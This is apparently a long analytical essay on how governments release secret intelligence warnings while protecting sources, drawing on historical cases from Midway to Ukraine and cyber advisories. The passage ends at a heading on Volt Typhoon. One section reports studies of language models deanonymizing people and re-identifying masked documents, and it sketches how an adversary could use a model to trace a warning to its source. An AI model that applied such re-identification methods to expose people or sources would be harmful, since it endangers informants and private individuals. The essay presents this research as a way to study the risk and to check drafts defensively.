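In 1942, American codebreakers planted a piece of information to find out where Japan would attack. In a speech that American Rhetoric reproduces, President Reagan recalled that they had deciphered enough Japanese traffic to know that an attack was coming, but not where. They suspected Midway, and thought it was the place the Japanese called "AF". The garrison there announced by radio, in plain language, that its water plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water, and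 this seemingly harmless detail confirmed that Midway was the target.

An agency can protect its source by releasing only details that it has also learned from a second source, or by making the details less specific. "A freight gate", for example, fits all of the organizer's stories. But the agency may not have a second source or know that it is looking at a trap. If it passes on the planted gate, it exposes the phone and also sends the guards to the wrong place. A rival government that receives warnings directly can spot the planted detail more easily than the organizer can, because it can read the warning itself and doesn't have to watch the port to see where guards are posted.

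### The pilot's words, 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a passenger jet that had strayed into Soviet airspace with 269 people aboard. The Soviet government at first denied knowing what had happened to it. The Reagan administration responded with recordings of the Soviet pilots. Secretary of State George Shultz quoted one of them saying "The target is destroyed," President Reagan played part of the tape on television, and Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick played it at the United Nations.

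Only someone listening to the pilots' radio could have had those words. The fullest account of the resulting damage is a classified NSA history by Tom Johnson, much of which the National Archives has released. According to Johnson, neither the American nor the Japanese listeners had picked up the ground controller, who was out of range. A Soviet engineer who noticed that only the pilots were audible could have used this to estimate the receiver's location.

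The administration also gave away a fact that wasn't on the tapes, that Japan's very secretive signals intelligence service was involved. When reporters asked why the tapes weren't ready, the presidential spokesman, Larry Speakes, drew on an NSA memo to the White House and mentioned the difficulty of working through Japanese. The public knew of the service's involvement by the end of the day. Speakes was explaining a delay and probably didn't think he was disclosing a source.

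The NSA had worded its secret report more discreetly. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the National Security Agency*, an early report on the shootdown, summarized the fighters' communications as showing a live missile firing. A public statement in that style would have revealed less, but it would also have been much easier for Moscow to deny. The tapes were so effective because they left the Soviet government little room to deny the shootdown. It admitted the shootdown on 6 September.

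Johnson concluded that the tapes and the flight tracking, taken alone, had done "virtually no damage", because the Soviets had known for years what the Americans could hear. He thought the harm to relations with the partner service was far more serious. Its government gave it instructions that hampered it in later cases of this kind. He thought the White House leaks that followed the tapes were worst of all. On 21 September the CIA director, William Casey, told officials it was time to "stop talking", apparently with little success.

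The evidence for these losses is decent but uneven. An NSA historian has reason to stress the harm that publicity does, so his finding that the tapes did almost none is fairly credible. His verdict on the leaks is harder to assess because the censors blacked out the details. The Intercept's *The KAL 007 Shootdown* (2017) reproduces an internal NSA article that names Japan and says the episode strained the relationship until at least the end of the Cold War. However, that article draws mostly on Johnson, so it is hardly an independent source.

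### The messages from East Berlin, 1986

Early on 5 April 1986 a bomb exploded in La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers. It killed an American soldier and a Turkish woman and injured 230 people, by Johnson's count. On 14 April, when American aircraft bombed Libya in retaliation, Reagan explained on television how he knew Libya was responsible.

In the address, reproduced in The History Reader's *President Ronald Reagan and Libya*, Reagan said that Tripoli had sent the order to attack to its embassy in East Berlin on 25 March. He said the embassy told Tripoli on 4 April that the attack would take place the next morning, and on 5 April reported a great success. He called the evidence direct, precise and irrefutable.

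Reagan gave the dates, sender, recipient and gist of three messages without mentioning an intercept, but very few kinds of source could supply all of that. "It could only have been SIGINT" (signals intelligence), Johnson wrote. That is slightly too strong, since a clerk in the embassy's code room could have copied all three messages. The distinction hardly mattered to Libya, because the sensible response to either leak was to stop trusting the ciphers.

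On 18 April Tripoli ordered posts abroad to stop sending enciphered messages, according to a later part of Johnson's history, also at the National Archives. The posts belonged to al-Marafiq, the Libyan organization whose representative in East Berlin had reported on the attack. This is the clearest loss in the three cases because it has a date and a specific order. The censors removed the passage that might have shown how long the stoppage lasted.

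The president's speech may not have been solely to blame. A magazine had already reported on 7 April that the United States was reading Libya's messages, and the *Financial Times* published more on 17 April, the day before the order. Reagan's envoys had been more careful and told allied heads of government about the intelligence in person, but that could protect very little once the same facts were on television.

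Exposure can also make a surviving source less useful, because its owners become afraid to share what it produces. In this case, the NSA created a new compartment called Spectre for its reports on terrorism, and at first sent them only on paper to named individuals. The State Department and the National Security Council complained that the system was slow and included reports that didn't seem sensitive. The agency gradually relented, first allowing electronic delivery outside Washington and later adding a special fax circuit in the city.

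Reagan's speech may have put a larger secret at risk. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to governments, including Libya's. Intel Today's *On This Day* (2024) relays *Washington Post* reporter Greg Miller's finding that Reagan appears to have jeopardized that operation. If Libya had traced the leak to the machines and told other customers, the Americans could have lost access to many countries' messages. The operation continued for many years, so this was a near miss at worst.

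An earlier warning in the same affair went better for the source, by luck. Libyan and East German officials met on 26 March, and the next day the State Department bluntly told East Germany's envoy in Washington to rein in Libyans who were plotting an attack in West Berlin. Files of the Stasi, the East German security service, later showed that the East Germans concluded the Americans had an agent in the planning group. US officials have since said that there was no human source and that all the evidence was technical.

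The East Germans noticed the timing and reasoned sensibly from it, but they seem to have trusted the ciphers too much and the planners too little. The intercepts stayed safe for another few weeks, but any Libyan whom the Stasi suspected was in danger. An agency that lets a false inference stand should remember that someone may suffer for it.

### The laptop plot, 2017

On 10 May 2017 President Trump met Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, and Sergey Kislyak, the Russian ambassador, in the Oval Office. Five days later the *Washington Post* reported that he had told them details of an Islamic State plot involving laptops on aircraft, and had thereby put a source at risk (summarized in Kruzel (2017), *The shifting explanations of Trump’s Russia disclosures*). The partner that supplied the intelligence, later identified as Israel, had not given permission to share it with Russia, according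 to the *Post*'s account in the Washington Free Beacon's *McMaster Stands by Calling Washington Post Story False*.

The *Post* had reported that Trump revealed information the partner hadn't authorized him to share. H. R. McMaster, the national security adviser, called the story false and told reporters, "At no time were intelligence sources or methods discussed." But the *Post* hadn't accused Trump of discussing them, as Talking Points Memo pointed out.

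Even if McMaster was telling the truth that no sources or methods were discussed, the source may still have been exposed. Reagan hadn't discussed sources or methods in 1986 either. If only a handful of people in Islamic State knew the details of the plot, the details pointed to those people, or to their computers and telephones. Russia was fighting in Syria and had its own reasons to want to know who had access to them.

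McMaster added that the president didn't know where the information came from, The Washington Times (2017) reported. This is more of a worry than the reassurance he intended, because a speaker who doesn't know the source can't tell which details would expose it. There was still a case for sharing something. Trump said he wanted to give Russia facts about terrorism and flight safety, and a general warning about laptops could have saved Russian passengers at little risk to anyone.

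This is the least well documented of the three losses. The *Post* relied on unnamed officials for its claim that the source was in danger, and the CIA and ODNI declined to comment, according to MPR News' *Trump talk with Russians 'wholly appropriate,' adviser says* (2017). None of this coverage established that the source stopped producing. Byman found that anger over most such breaches was short-lived, and Israel's probably was too. The newspaper coverage also spread the story far beyond two Russian officials, so if the source did stop producing, it would be hard to know which disclosure was responsible.

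### What language models can recover

A person could have made each of these inferences in an afternoon. A machine that could make thousands of them with little effort, by comparing every report with everything else its owner has on file, would be more worrying. Researchers have tested something similar on interviews, online profiles and court rulings, though apparently not on intelligence reports.

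In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarized each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify the person. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%). When it named somebody, it was right 90% of the time, and each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

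The same team compared language models with an older statistical method on a larger task, linking forum accounts to LinkedIn profiles. When required to be right 99% of the time, the older method found 0.1% of the matches and the language models found 45.1%. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their real names probably aren't trying very hard to hide, so the share would be lower for people who are.

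In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people, removed the direct identifiers, and had 15 model configurations try to identify each person. The best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Without web search, three of the models still did so in 15% to 28% of the interviews, using what they had learned in training.

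The researchers then applied further protection to 143 interviews and reran 12 of the configurations. The first figure is so high because they had chosen interviews that at least one configuration had already solved.

| Treatment of the interview | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| Direct identifiers removed, no further change | 75.1% |
| Software masks remaining names, places and similar terms | 62.0% |
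| The same masking, followed by paraphrase | 45.9% |
| A trained model picks out risky passages, which the researchers delete | 35.1% |
| False details replace the identifying ones | 34.2% |

Masking names gave fairly little protection because a job, a project and a span of years can identify somebody without a name. After masking, at least one configuration still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews. Using false details worked best on average, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. ODNI's consistency rule would also bar false details from a tearline.

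Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, masked names, dates, places and similar items in Wikipedia biographies and had a small language model try to restore them. With no other documents to consult, the model restored about 6% of the items exactly. This rose to about 8% when it could consult Wikipedia's non-biographical articles, about 10% when it also had other people's biographies, and 80% when the documents included the original of the masked biography. On court rulings, the same model restored under 1% with nothing to consult and 66% with the originals.

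That jump may be the most relevant result for intercepts. Unlike most outsiders who read a sanitized report, the target of an intercept often has the original, because he wrote it. Libya, for example, had its own copies of the three Berlin messages. A government with a good archive could use a model to find which of its messages or documents best matches a foreign warning, and then look at who had sent, carried or read that item. Paraphrase would make matching harder than it was with the masked biographies, which kept all their other words, but the model could still use the facts.

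The identification rates carry over much less well. Wen and Li's interviews each contained around 800 words of answers, whereas the port tearline has fewer than 40. Their models also depended on the public web. The models got the answer 91% of the time once the right name appeared in a search result, and most of their failures occurred because the search didn't find it. No web page lists the agency's access to a mobile network. Above all, the models had to name the speaker or the person described, whereas the attacker has to work out who or what supplied the report. That may be something the attacker doesn't know exists, such as a flaw in its own equipment.

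Other differences favor the attacker. A rival service has files that no university could test with, and it can pool years of warnings, as the mosaic theory describes. The models in these experiments are also no longer the best available, so an attacker would probably do better today. The experiments are therefore good evidence that masking and rewording leave usable clues, but they don't reliably measure how often a tearline would expose its source.

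An agency could use the method to check its own drafts. Wen and Li trained the model behind the fourth row of the table on records of earlier attacks, and it halved the attackers' success while marking less than 3% of the text. A disclosure officer could similarly give a model the draft warning, a list of possible sources and the agency's best guess at what the target knows. The model could then identify the most likely source and the words that point to it, which might well include "east".

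## Is a warning believed when its sources are withheld, and what does releasing it cost?

The warning that best protects its source may also be the least convincing. Port Averill's head of security has to decide whether to pay for several nights of extra guards on the word of an agency that won't tell her how it knows. With the whole file, she could check whether the source had been right before, how he learned about the van, and whether anyone else had reported the same plan.

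### Judging a report without its source

Many Western services record such checks in a two-part grade called the Admiralty code. A letter from A to F rates the reliability of the source, and a number from 1 to 6 rates the credibility of the information. F and 6 mean the grader can't judge. The two are graded separately because a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. A reliable informer may repeat a false rumor, for example. A report gets a 1 only if independent sources confirm it, so the port warning couldn't get a 1 because it rests on one telephone call.

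Sanitization removes most of what the head of security would need to work out a grade herself. She can still judge the agency by how its earlier warnings turned out, what it might gain from alarming her, and whether it is acting on the warning itself. If its own staff keep using the east gate, she will have reason to doubt the warning. But the agency's record reflects both good and bad sources, and she doesn't know which kind produced this warning.

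Corroboration looks easier to recover, since she can count the warnings that reach her. Suppose she initially puts the chance of a real plot at 20%, and a warning like this one is four times as likely to arrive if the plot is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the warning raises her estimate to 50%. A second warning of the same quality raises it to 80%, and a third to 94%, at which point she would probably close the port.

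The arithmetic holds only if the three warnings are independent. If the Coast Guard, the city police and a foreign service are all passing on the same telephone call, the second and third warnings add no evidence, and her estimate should stay at 50%. Cover sources can also cause this kind of false corroboration, known as circular reporting.

Sanitization makes the mistake harder to catch. Each service cuts the date of the call and the names of the speakers, which would have shown her that the three reports had one origin. Paraphrasing then makes the copies look different. The problem is worse between governments, because a service that receives a partner's intelligence is usually not allowed to say where it came from.

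### What Iraq did to trust

American and British claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion gave later recipients good reason to be wary. One claim was that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Italian military intelligence began sending Washington reports of a deal in late 2001. In November 2002 French officials told the Americans that they also had information about an attempted purchase, which looked like confirmation. In March 2003, about two weeks before the war, the US government learned that the French assessment rested on the same documents it had itself just given to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international body that inspects nuclear sites. The documents were forgeries. (Britain maintained that it had separate intelligence.)

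The IAEA established this within weeks of receiving copies of the documents, partly by checking the names and dates in them. A reader given only a sanitized sentence about "reporting from a foreign service" would have had no such details to check.

In a second claim that failed, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003 that four human sources had described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Nearly all the detail came from one of them, an Iraqi engineer in Germany with the code name Curveball. German intelligence, which had ordinary reasons for protecting an informer, would not let the Americans question him before the war. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labeled another of the four a fabricator, but the people who prepared the speech didn't know that. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made his story up.

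In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most major judgments in the 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reporting, according to Croucher (2026), in *Scary intel drops are their own kind of dirty bomb*. In a few important cases it found "layering", in which analysts built new assessments on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. A committee majority concluded in 2008 that some officials' public statements had gone beyond the intelligence or contradicted it. Croucher writes that officials removed the uncertainty twice, first in the estimate and again when they presented it to the public.

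### The warnings about Ukraine

In mid-October 2021 President Biden's advisers briefed him on evidence from intercepts, human sources and satellite images that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine on several fronts. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, gives the fullest recent account of what he did with that evidence. Much of the account relies on what the officials involved later told journalists, so it may be slightly biased in their favor.

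The Americans began with private warnings to a few leaders and ended with announcements to everyone. These were some of the main steps:

| Date | Audience | What the United States shared |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 October 2021 | Leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy | Some details of the intelligence on an invasion |
| 2 November | Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | Strong indications of a large-scale attack |
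| Mid-November | NATO's 30 ambassadors | An assessment downgraded for a classified meeting |
| 3 December | Readers of the *Washington Post* | A plan involving up to 175,000 troops, with a map and satellite photographs |
| 12 January 2022 | Zelensky | A plan to seize Hostomel airport and use it to speed the capture of Kyiv |
| 14 January | The public | Russian operatives in place to stage an attack on their own side |
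| 28 January | The public | Field hospitals and blood supplies near the border |
| 3 February | The public | A plan for a fake video of Ukrainian atrocities, with actors as mourners |
| 22 February | Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba | The units about to attack, their targets and the order of events |

On 22 January 2022 Britain's Foreign Office published its own intelligence, naming a former Ukrainian member of parliament, Yevhen Murayev, as a possible Kremlin choice to lead a government in Kyiv. It gave no source, and Murayev dismissed the claim.

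Biden also warned the Russians. In early November he sent William Burns, the CIA director, to Moscow, where Burns spoke to Vladimir Putin by telephone and described what would follow an invasion. Biden wanted Putin "to know what he knew", according to OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022). Putin was the one recipient who needed no proof, because he knew his own plans, but he also had the most to gain from learning that the Americans knew them. Burns returned believing that Putin had already decided to attack.

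### Who doubted it, and why

At the October summit only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. In November Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, briefed NATO's ambassadors. Those from Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states agreed with her, but the French and Germans did not. Others thought the troops were on exercise, or were there to frighten Ukraine into concessions. The allies asked for more proof, and the United States and Britain supplied some. Jones writes that the Americans withheld raw intelligence in case it leaked, and that the French and Germans remained unconvinced.

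It would be easy to conclude that the missing sources caused the disbelief. Britain and Canada belong to the Five Eyes and could presumably see more of the evidence. But the Baltic states don't belong, and they believed it anyway, probably because they had long expected the worst from Russia. Many readers inside the Biden administration doubted at first too, although they had the sourcing. Jon Finer, then the principal deputy national security adviser, admitted this in a speech reported in AFCEA's *Doubling Down on Transparency and Downgraded Intelligence*. (AFCEA is a US association for people who work in military communications and intelligence.)

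The French and German officials who doubted the warning also argued that Russia had too few troops on the border to occupy Ukraine. They were largely right about the troops, while the Americans wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. But the French and Germans mistakenly assumed that Putin shared their assessment. Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, explains why this mistake was so hard to correct. Anyone could buy satellite pictures of Russian tanks, so there was plenty of evidence of what Russia could do but little of what Putin intended. When people lack insight into someone else's thinking, they tend to substitute their own.

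Some governments had reasons to hope the warning was wrong. In his memoir, Biden mentions Germany's dependence on Russian energy and a European reluctance to rely on Washington after the tensions of Donald Trump's first term (excerpted in Parry (2026), *Biden Reveals Private Warning to Putin Before Russia’s Ukraine Invasion*). Biden is not a neutral witness, but Germany did depend on Russian energy.

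Zelensky's case was different because his country was the target. He told Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, that the information wasn't specific enough, and he feared that repeating it would cause an economic panic. He also reasoned that if the danger was so urgent, the Americans should have sent advanced weapons much earlier. Judging the warning by American actions was sensible for somebody who couldn't see the sources, but it misled him, because Washington was holding back partly for fear of provoking Russia.

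Ukraine's requests for detail mostly failed. Kuleba pressed for specifics in mid-November and got none, and in January Zelensky was still frustrated that the Americans wouldn't say more about their sources. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said publicly on 20 November that his service and the Americans had reached almost the same view of when Russia would attack. This was weak confirmation, because he also said that the Americans were sharing their assessments with him, and the two countries had been pooling intelligence on Russia for years. Britain's agreement with Washington had the same weakness. A careful French analyst could still have wondered whether the three services were relying on separate sources.

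After about a month of briefings, the allies still disagreed about the intelligence but agreed to plan together in case it was right. It may be enough for a warning to get a skeptical partner to prepare, which is a much more modest aim than convincing it. The head of security can put two more guards on the east gate even if he thinks the plot is probably nonsense.

### Clearing a secret for the public

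Biden himself made the decision to declassify, which settled the usual argument over who had the authority. A team led by the National Security Council staff, which coordinates policy for the president, then picked out secret information that might spoil Russia's military plans or its propaganda. The team sent its choices to the intelligence agencies, whose experts decided what they could declassify and share. The agencies would not reveal how they had learned it. Jones reports that they were hesitant to publish some of their most sensitive material.

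In the usual procedure, described earlier, an originator has seven working days to answer a request for foreign release. On 22 February 2022 Brett Holmgren, the State Department's intelligence chief, got a release approved in 15 minutes. He was in a meeting of cabinet-level officials when they learned that the invasion was about to begin, and Kuleba was elsewhere in the building. Blinken, Haines and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, sent Holmgren out with one of Haines's deputies to draft a warning that could be shared with Kuleba. Holmgren got it cleared and delivered it, and Kuleba told Zelensky to prepare the country for war. The speed is impressive, but few warnings start with the heads of the relevant agencies already in one meeting.

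The administration later made the arrangement more formal. Finer said that the National Security Council staff and ODNI reviewed and approved what he called "strategic downgrades". They gave priority to subjects such as attacks on civilians and Russian operations staged to look like someone else's. Officials adopted eight principles for releases that support diplomacy. A release had to serve a defined policy objective, fit with other measures, put allies and partners first, and go through the intelligence agencies' normal coordination. It had to be credible and easy for its audience to understand, and officials had to weigh its benefits against the risk to sources.

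The remaining principle is that a release should contain information that isn't available in open sources. Readers don't need an intelligence agency to tell them what is already public, but unpublished facts are the most likely to expose a source.

The releases differed a lot in how much they gave away about their sources. A commercial satellite or a local resident with a telephone could have spotted a field hospital, so mentioning one revealed little. Far fewer people would have known about the plan for a fake video with mourners, and Russian investigators could have started with a list of them. The public also wanted evidence for this claim more than for any other. When Ned Price, the State Department spokesman, announced it, a reporter repeatedly asked for evidence, and Price answered in effect that the declassified statement was the evidence.

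Where they could, officials got around the problem by having others publish the evidence. Stacey Dixon, then Haines's deputy, said the agencies had asked commercial satellite companies to publicize images because the agencies would have had to declassify their own before releasing them, according to FedScoop's *Intelligence community navigating role of alerting public through information disclosures*. Like the U-2 photographs of Cuba in 1962, these images let outsiders check part of the story, but they couldn't show what Putin meant to do with the tanks.

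### What the releases achieved

The disclosures didn't stop the war. Dixon recalled "a window of hope" that they might, and Price had said they were meant to dissuade Russia. Jones argues that this was too much to expect of publicity, because Biden had ruled out sending American troops, and Putin believed his army would win quickly and Russia could live with sanctions. Jones seems right, because exposure hurts a government that depends on secrecy or its reputation, and Putin could do without either once the invasion had started.

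The releases were more effective with everyone else. Finer said that by the first day of the war Washington and its allies had already worked out sanctions, export controls and military aid, which would normally have taken weeks. Planning together since November must have helped, though Russian columns driving toward Kyiv would have united the allies fairly quickly anyway. Advance warning of staged provocations also made it harder for Russia to present the invasion as self-defense, at least in the West.

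Blinken believed that publicly calling Putin out had delayed the attack, and Jones also thinks the disclosures disrupted Russian plans. They may be right, but the evidence comes almost entirely from the American side. US intelligence had pointed to 16 or 17 February, and the invasion began on the 24th. Outside observers can't tell whether publicity delayed the attack or the analysts got the date wrong.

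Days after the invasion, Harrington, who was an intelligence fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, asked whether the intelligence had been wrong if the fake video never appeared, or whether the Russians had dropped the idea because the Americans announced it. Outsiders couldn't tell, and a government that won't discuss its sources can't settle the matter. A warning that works may therefore damage the reputation of whoever gave it. Finer's claim that publicity deterred China from sending Russia substantial lethal aid has the same weakness, since China had other reasons to hold back.

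### What is known about lost sources

Biden writes that he accepted the risk of exposing sources, but it is unknown how much intelligence the releases lost. No government appears to have publicly identified a person, an intercept or a sensor that stopped producing because of them, whereas in 1986 Libya ordered an end to the use of its ciphers. The lack of reported losses is only weak evidence that little was lost, because an agency that loses a source has good reason to keep it secret.

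There is some better evidence that the damage wasn't immediate. After two months of public releases, the Americans could still tell Kuleba which units would attack and in what order. Intercepts also showed Russian military and intelligence officers complaining that their plans kept appearing in public, according to press reporting from February 2022 that Jones cites. So at least some collection survived. (By letting this become public, officials also told the Russians that somebody was listening to their complaints about being listened to.)

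The losses might come later and be harder to notice. Jones points out that each release shows an adversary which organization or person the United States is collecting against, so the adversary can tighten security there. The Cipher Brief's *The Slippery Slope of Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine*, an opinion piece from the first months of the war, warned that every public release could end access to a fragile source and make Russian activity harder to understand in future. Neither work can establish how often this happened. Russia's services probably did spend time hunting for moles, which was useful to the United States unless it had real ones who could be caught.

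The decision still looks defensible. By the rough arithmetic used earlier for the port, a small chance of saving a country from surprise can outweigh a large chance of losing one good source. The evidence also came from intercepts, people and satellites, so Russian investigators had several possible explanations to check for many of the leaked facts. A government with one source would have taken a much bigger risk. Burns wanted releases to remain "the exception, not the rule", and said that recklessness was the surest way to lose good intelligence.

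### The cost in trust

The skeptics worry at least as much about credibility as about sources. American officials first named a likely date for the invasion, then gave ranges, and then stopped giving dates. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, from the British defense institute RUSI, notes that critics had mocked the warnings by citing the boy who cried wolf. If Putin had waited until April, the warnings might have looked foolish even though the intelligence behind them was sound.

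At the Security Council on 17 February, Blinken alluded to Iraq without naming it, acknowledging that some people were recalling earlier cases in which intelligence "ultimately did not bear out".

The success in February also tempted officials to lower their standards. A few weeks into the war, Washington said publicly that Russia might use chemical weapons in Ukraine. Three US officials then told NBC News that there was no evidence Russia had moved any such weapons nearby, and one said the intelligence didn't have to be "solid" because the aim was to get ahead of Putin. Croucher, who recounts this, recommends that governments state how confident they are in each claim they publish. A confidence level usually reveals little about the source, and it would have distinguished the troop buildup, which anyone could see, from the chemical weapons claim, which was closer to a guess. But officials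 who release intelligence to frighten an adversary may not want to admit low confidence in it.

Harrington also saw a risk that intelligence officers who feared politicians would publish their best material might keep it from everyone except the most senior officials, leaving the people who draft policy less informed. Something similar happened after Reagan's speech about Libya, when the NSA put its terrorism reports into a new compartment. The material for Ukraine was also chosen by starting with what would be useful against Russia. Choosing material this way was harmless when the intelligence was good, but it had done the damage in 2003.

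### Telling an inspector instead of the world

A government that catches another breaking an agreement can publish its evidence and risk the source, or stay silent and let the violation continue. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that an international organization can ease this dilemma by taking the evidence in confidence, analyzing it and acting on it without making it public. They valued such organizations for their ability to keep information secret, while most scholars had valued them for making it public.

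The IAEA is their main example. In a closed session in 1993, its governing board saw American satellite images of sites where North Korea appeared to be hiding nuclear waste. The agency then demanded to inspect the sites. If North Korea had agreed, the inspectors could have taken their own samples and reported what they found without mentioning the images. Their visit would have served as an honest cover source and also tested the intelligence. Secrecy protected the source, but North Korea refused the inspection and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

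To test the idea more widely, Carnegie and Carson compiled new data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that member states shared more intelligence once the IAEA became better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing fits the theory closely. The drop in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute to better secrecy alone, because the IAEA also gained wider inspection rights from the 1990s on, and the Cold War had ended. The count also leaves out any facilities that nobody has found.

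The arrangement has drawbacks even if it works. Carnegie and Carson note that it gives the governments that supply intelligence a subtle form of influence, presumably because they can report their rivals and keep quiet about their friends. It also conflicts with the openness expected of international bodies. An accused government may reasonably ask to see evidence that the inspectors have promised to keep secret. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, thought that such sharing created risks for both inspectors and intelligence agencies, but that arms control couldn't be verified effectively without it.

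Publicizing a violation can expose sources, and in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that it can also weaken the rule it is meant to defend. Other states learn that violations are more common than they thought, and each violation looks more threatening, so they may feel they must respond in kind. A confidential report to an inspector avoids both effects. But it can't rally the public, as the Ukraine releases did, and it needs an existing inspectorate that both sides more or less trust.

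### A warning to Moscow, 2024

On 7 March 2024, two years into the war in Ukraine, the American embassy in Moscow announced that extremists had "imminent plans" to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts. It told US citizens to avoid crowds for the next 48 hours. American officials also warned the Russian government privately, under the US duty-to-warn policy, and later said they had named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of Moscow, as a possible target.

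The 48 hours passed without an attack. On 19 March Putin told the leaders of the FSB, Russia's security service, that the Western warnings were provocative and resembled blackmail intended to frighten and destabilize Russian society. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at the Crocus City Hall. A branch of Islamic State claimed responsibility.

Russian officials said afterward that the information had been too general to use. If the Americans did name the hall, that explanation seems incomplete, since guards can protect a named building without knowing who will attack it. But the warning apparently didn't identify the attackers, which is what a security service most wants to know. The Americans seem to have shared only what they thought necessary, for fear that Russia would discover their sources.

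The time limit probably did harm, because a public warning that covers 48 hours can lead people to relax once they have passed. Washington had also spent two years releasing intelligence partly to embarrass Moscow. Putin therefore had a motive to dismiss this warning as more of the same, and he could not check it without trusting the Americans. He may also have been focused on Ukraine, which he later implicated in the attack without producing good evidence.

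Putin had reacted differently in December 2017, when he telephoned President Trump to thank him for a CIA tip that had helped Russia stop an attack in St. Petersburg. Relations were poor then too, though much less so. The tip also led the FSB to suspects and explosives, so the Russians could confirm it themselves.

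## How do governments warn of cyberattacks they detected in secret?

Recipients can often check a cyberattack warning themselves, as the Russians could with the St. Petersburg tip. A company can search its own computers for the intruders, and if it finds them, it no longer matters much how the government knew. Governments have issued such warnings for years, sometimes about hackers their intelligence services were secretly watching, so these warnings are the closest tested model for warnings about other technical incidents.

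### What defenders need

Suppose hackers working for a foreign government have broken into the network that runs Port Averill's cranes. An agency knows this because it has secret access to the server the hackers use to control their intrusions. The port's technicians could use four kinds of information.

| Information | Example | Use to the port | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw | A bug in the port's remote-login software | Shows how the hackers get in | Little if the bug is public; if it isn't, that somebody else has found it or seen it used |
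| Behavior | The hackers copy the file that holds all the passwords | Helps technicians recognize them even if they change tools | That somebody has examined a victim's computers or can see the hackers' commands |
| Traces | A program's name and the internet address it contacts | Can be searched for automatically | Where somebody must have been looking |
| The fix | Update the software and change the passwords | Closes the gap | Almost nothing if the bug is public |

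Security specialists call the traces "indicators of compromise". A common one is a file's hash, a string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Identical copies of a program have the same hash, so defenders can search for it in minutes. But changing a single character in the program produces a different hash, so attackers can make the old one useless almost as fast, though they take longer to change their behavior.

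How much a trace reveals about its source depends on where the hackers have left it. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that somebody is watching their server, and a 90% chance that any leak would come from a victim. If they have installed a program on 12 networks, and a victim was as likely as a watcher to supply its hash, seeing the hash in a public warning leaves their estimate that the server is being watched at 10%. If the program has never left the server, no victim could have supplied the hash, and their estimate rises to 100%. That hash wouldn't help the port find the intruders, because the program isn't on its computers yet, but it could help the port block the program later.

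Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, said in 2022 that "what we know is often not sensitive, it is how we know it", according to CyberScoop's *NSA cyber chief says Ukraine war is compelling more intelligence sharing*. Governments can describe most flaws and fixes without revealing how they learned of them, but describing a trace that existed in only one place reveals where they found it.

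### From a secret detection to a public advisory

No US agency appears to have published its full procedure for turning secret intelligence into a public advisory. Officials' remarks and the advisories themselves suggest roughly how it works, and the crane case can supply the missing steps.

After the agency sees the hackers' programs and a list of victims on the server, it looks for the same traces somewhere less sensitive. Its officers can ask the port to search its records, or ask a company whose security software runs on millions of computers whether it has seen a particular file. If the port finds the program, the agency has a second copy that didn't come from the secret operation, and can publish that copy's hash. The port's copy is then a genuine cover source, like the Mexican copy of the Zimmermann telegram.

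The NSA does much of its work with companies at its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which opened in late 2020 in an unclassified building outside the headquarters fence. NSA's *Cybersecurity Collaboration Center* lists combining intelligence leads with other information among the center's tasks. An official told AFCEA that comparing what the agency knew with what the private sector knew had helped the agency identify attackers faster.

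During the search, intruders in the port's network may be reading the technicians' email. If they see a message asking about a particular file, they could realize that somebody knows about it. The officers would do better to visit or telephone.

Next, the writers remove anything the agency could have learned only from the server, such as programs the hackers haven't used yet or the names of victims who don't know they were hacked. If an important trace appears only on the server, the agency can still give advice that covers it without mentioning it. For example, the advice "Update your remote-login software" would protect the port from a bug that the agency saw the hackers discussing.

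Finally, several agencies publish the advisory together, often with help from companies. They do this mainly to reach more defenders and to be believed, but joint publication also makes it harder for the attackers to tell who contributed which trace.

An agency can also use a trace without showing it to the people it protects. The NSA runs a free service for defense contractors that checks the internet names their computers look up and blocks the malicious ones. In its review of 2022, the NSA acknowledged that some of the indicators behind its services for contractors come from its signals intelligence. The blocking works without showing contractors the list of malicious names, so they can't leak it. The hackers may notice that their program can no longer connect, but they have to work out why. More than 150 companies were using the NSA's free services in 2022.

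### Volt Typhoon, 2023

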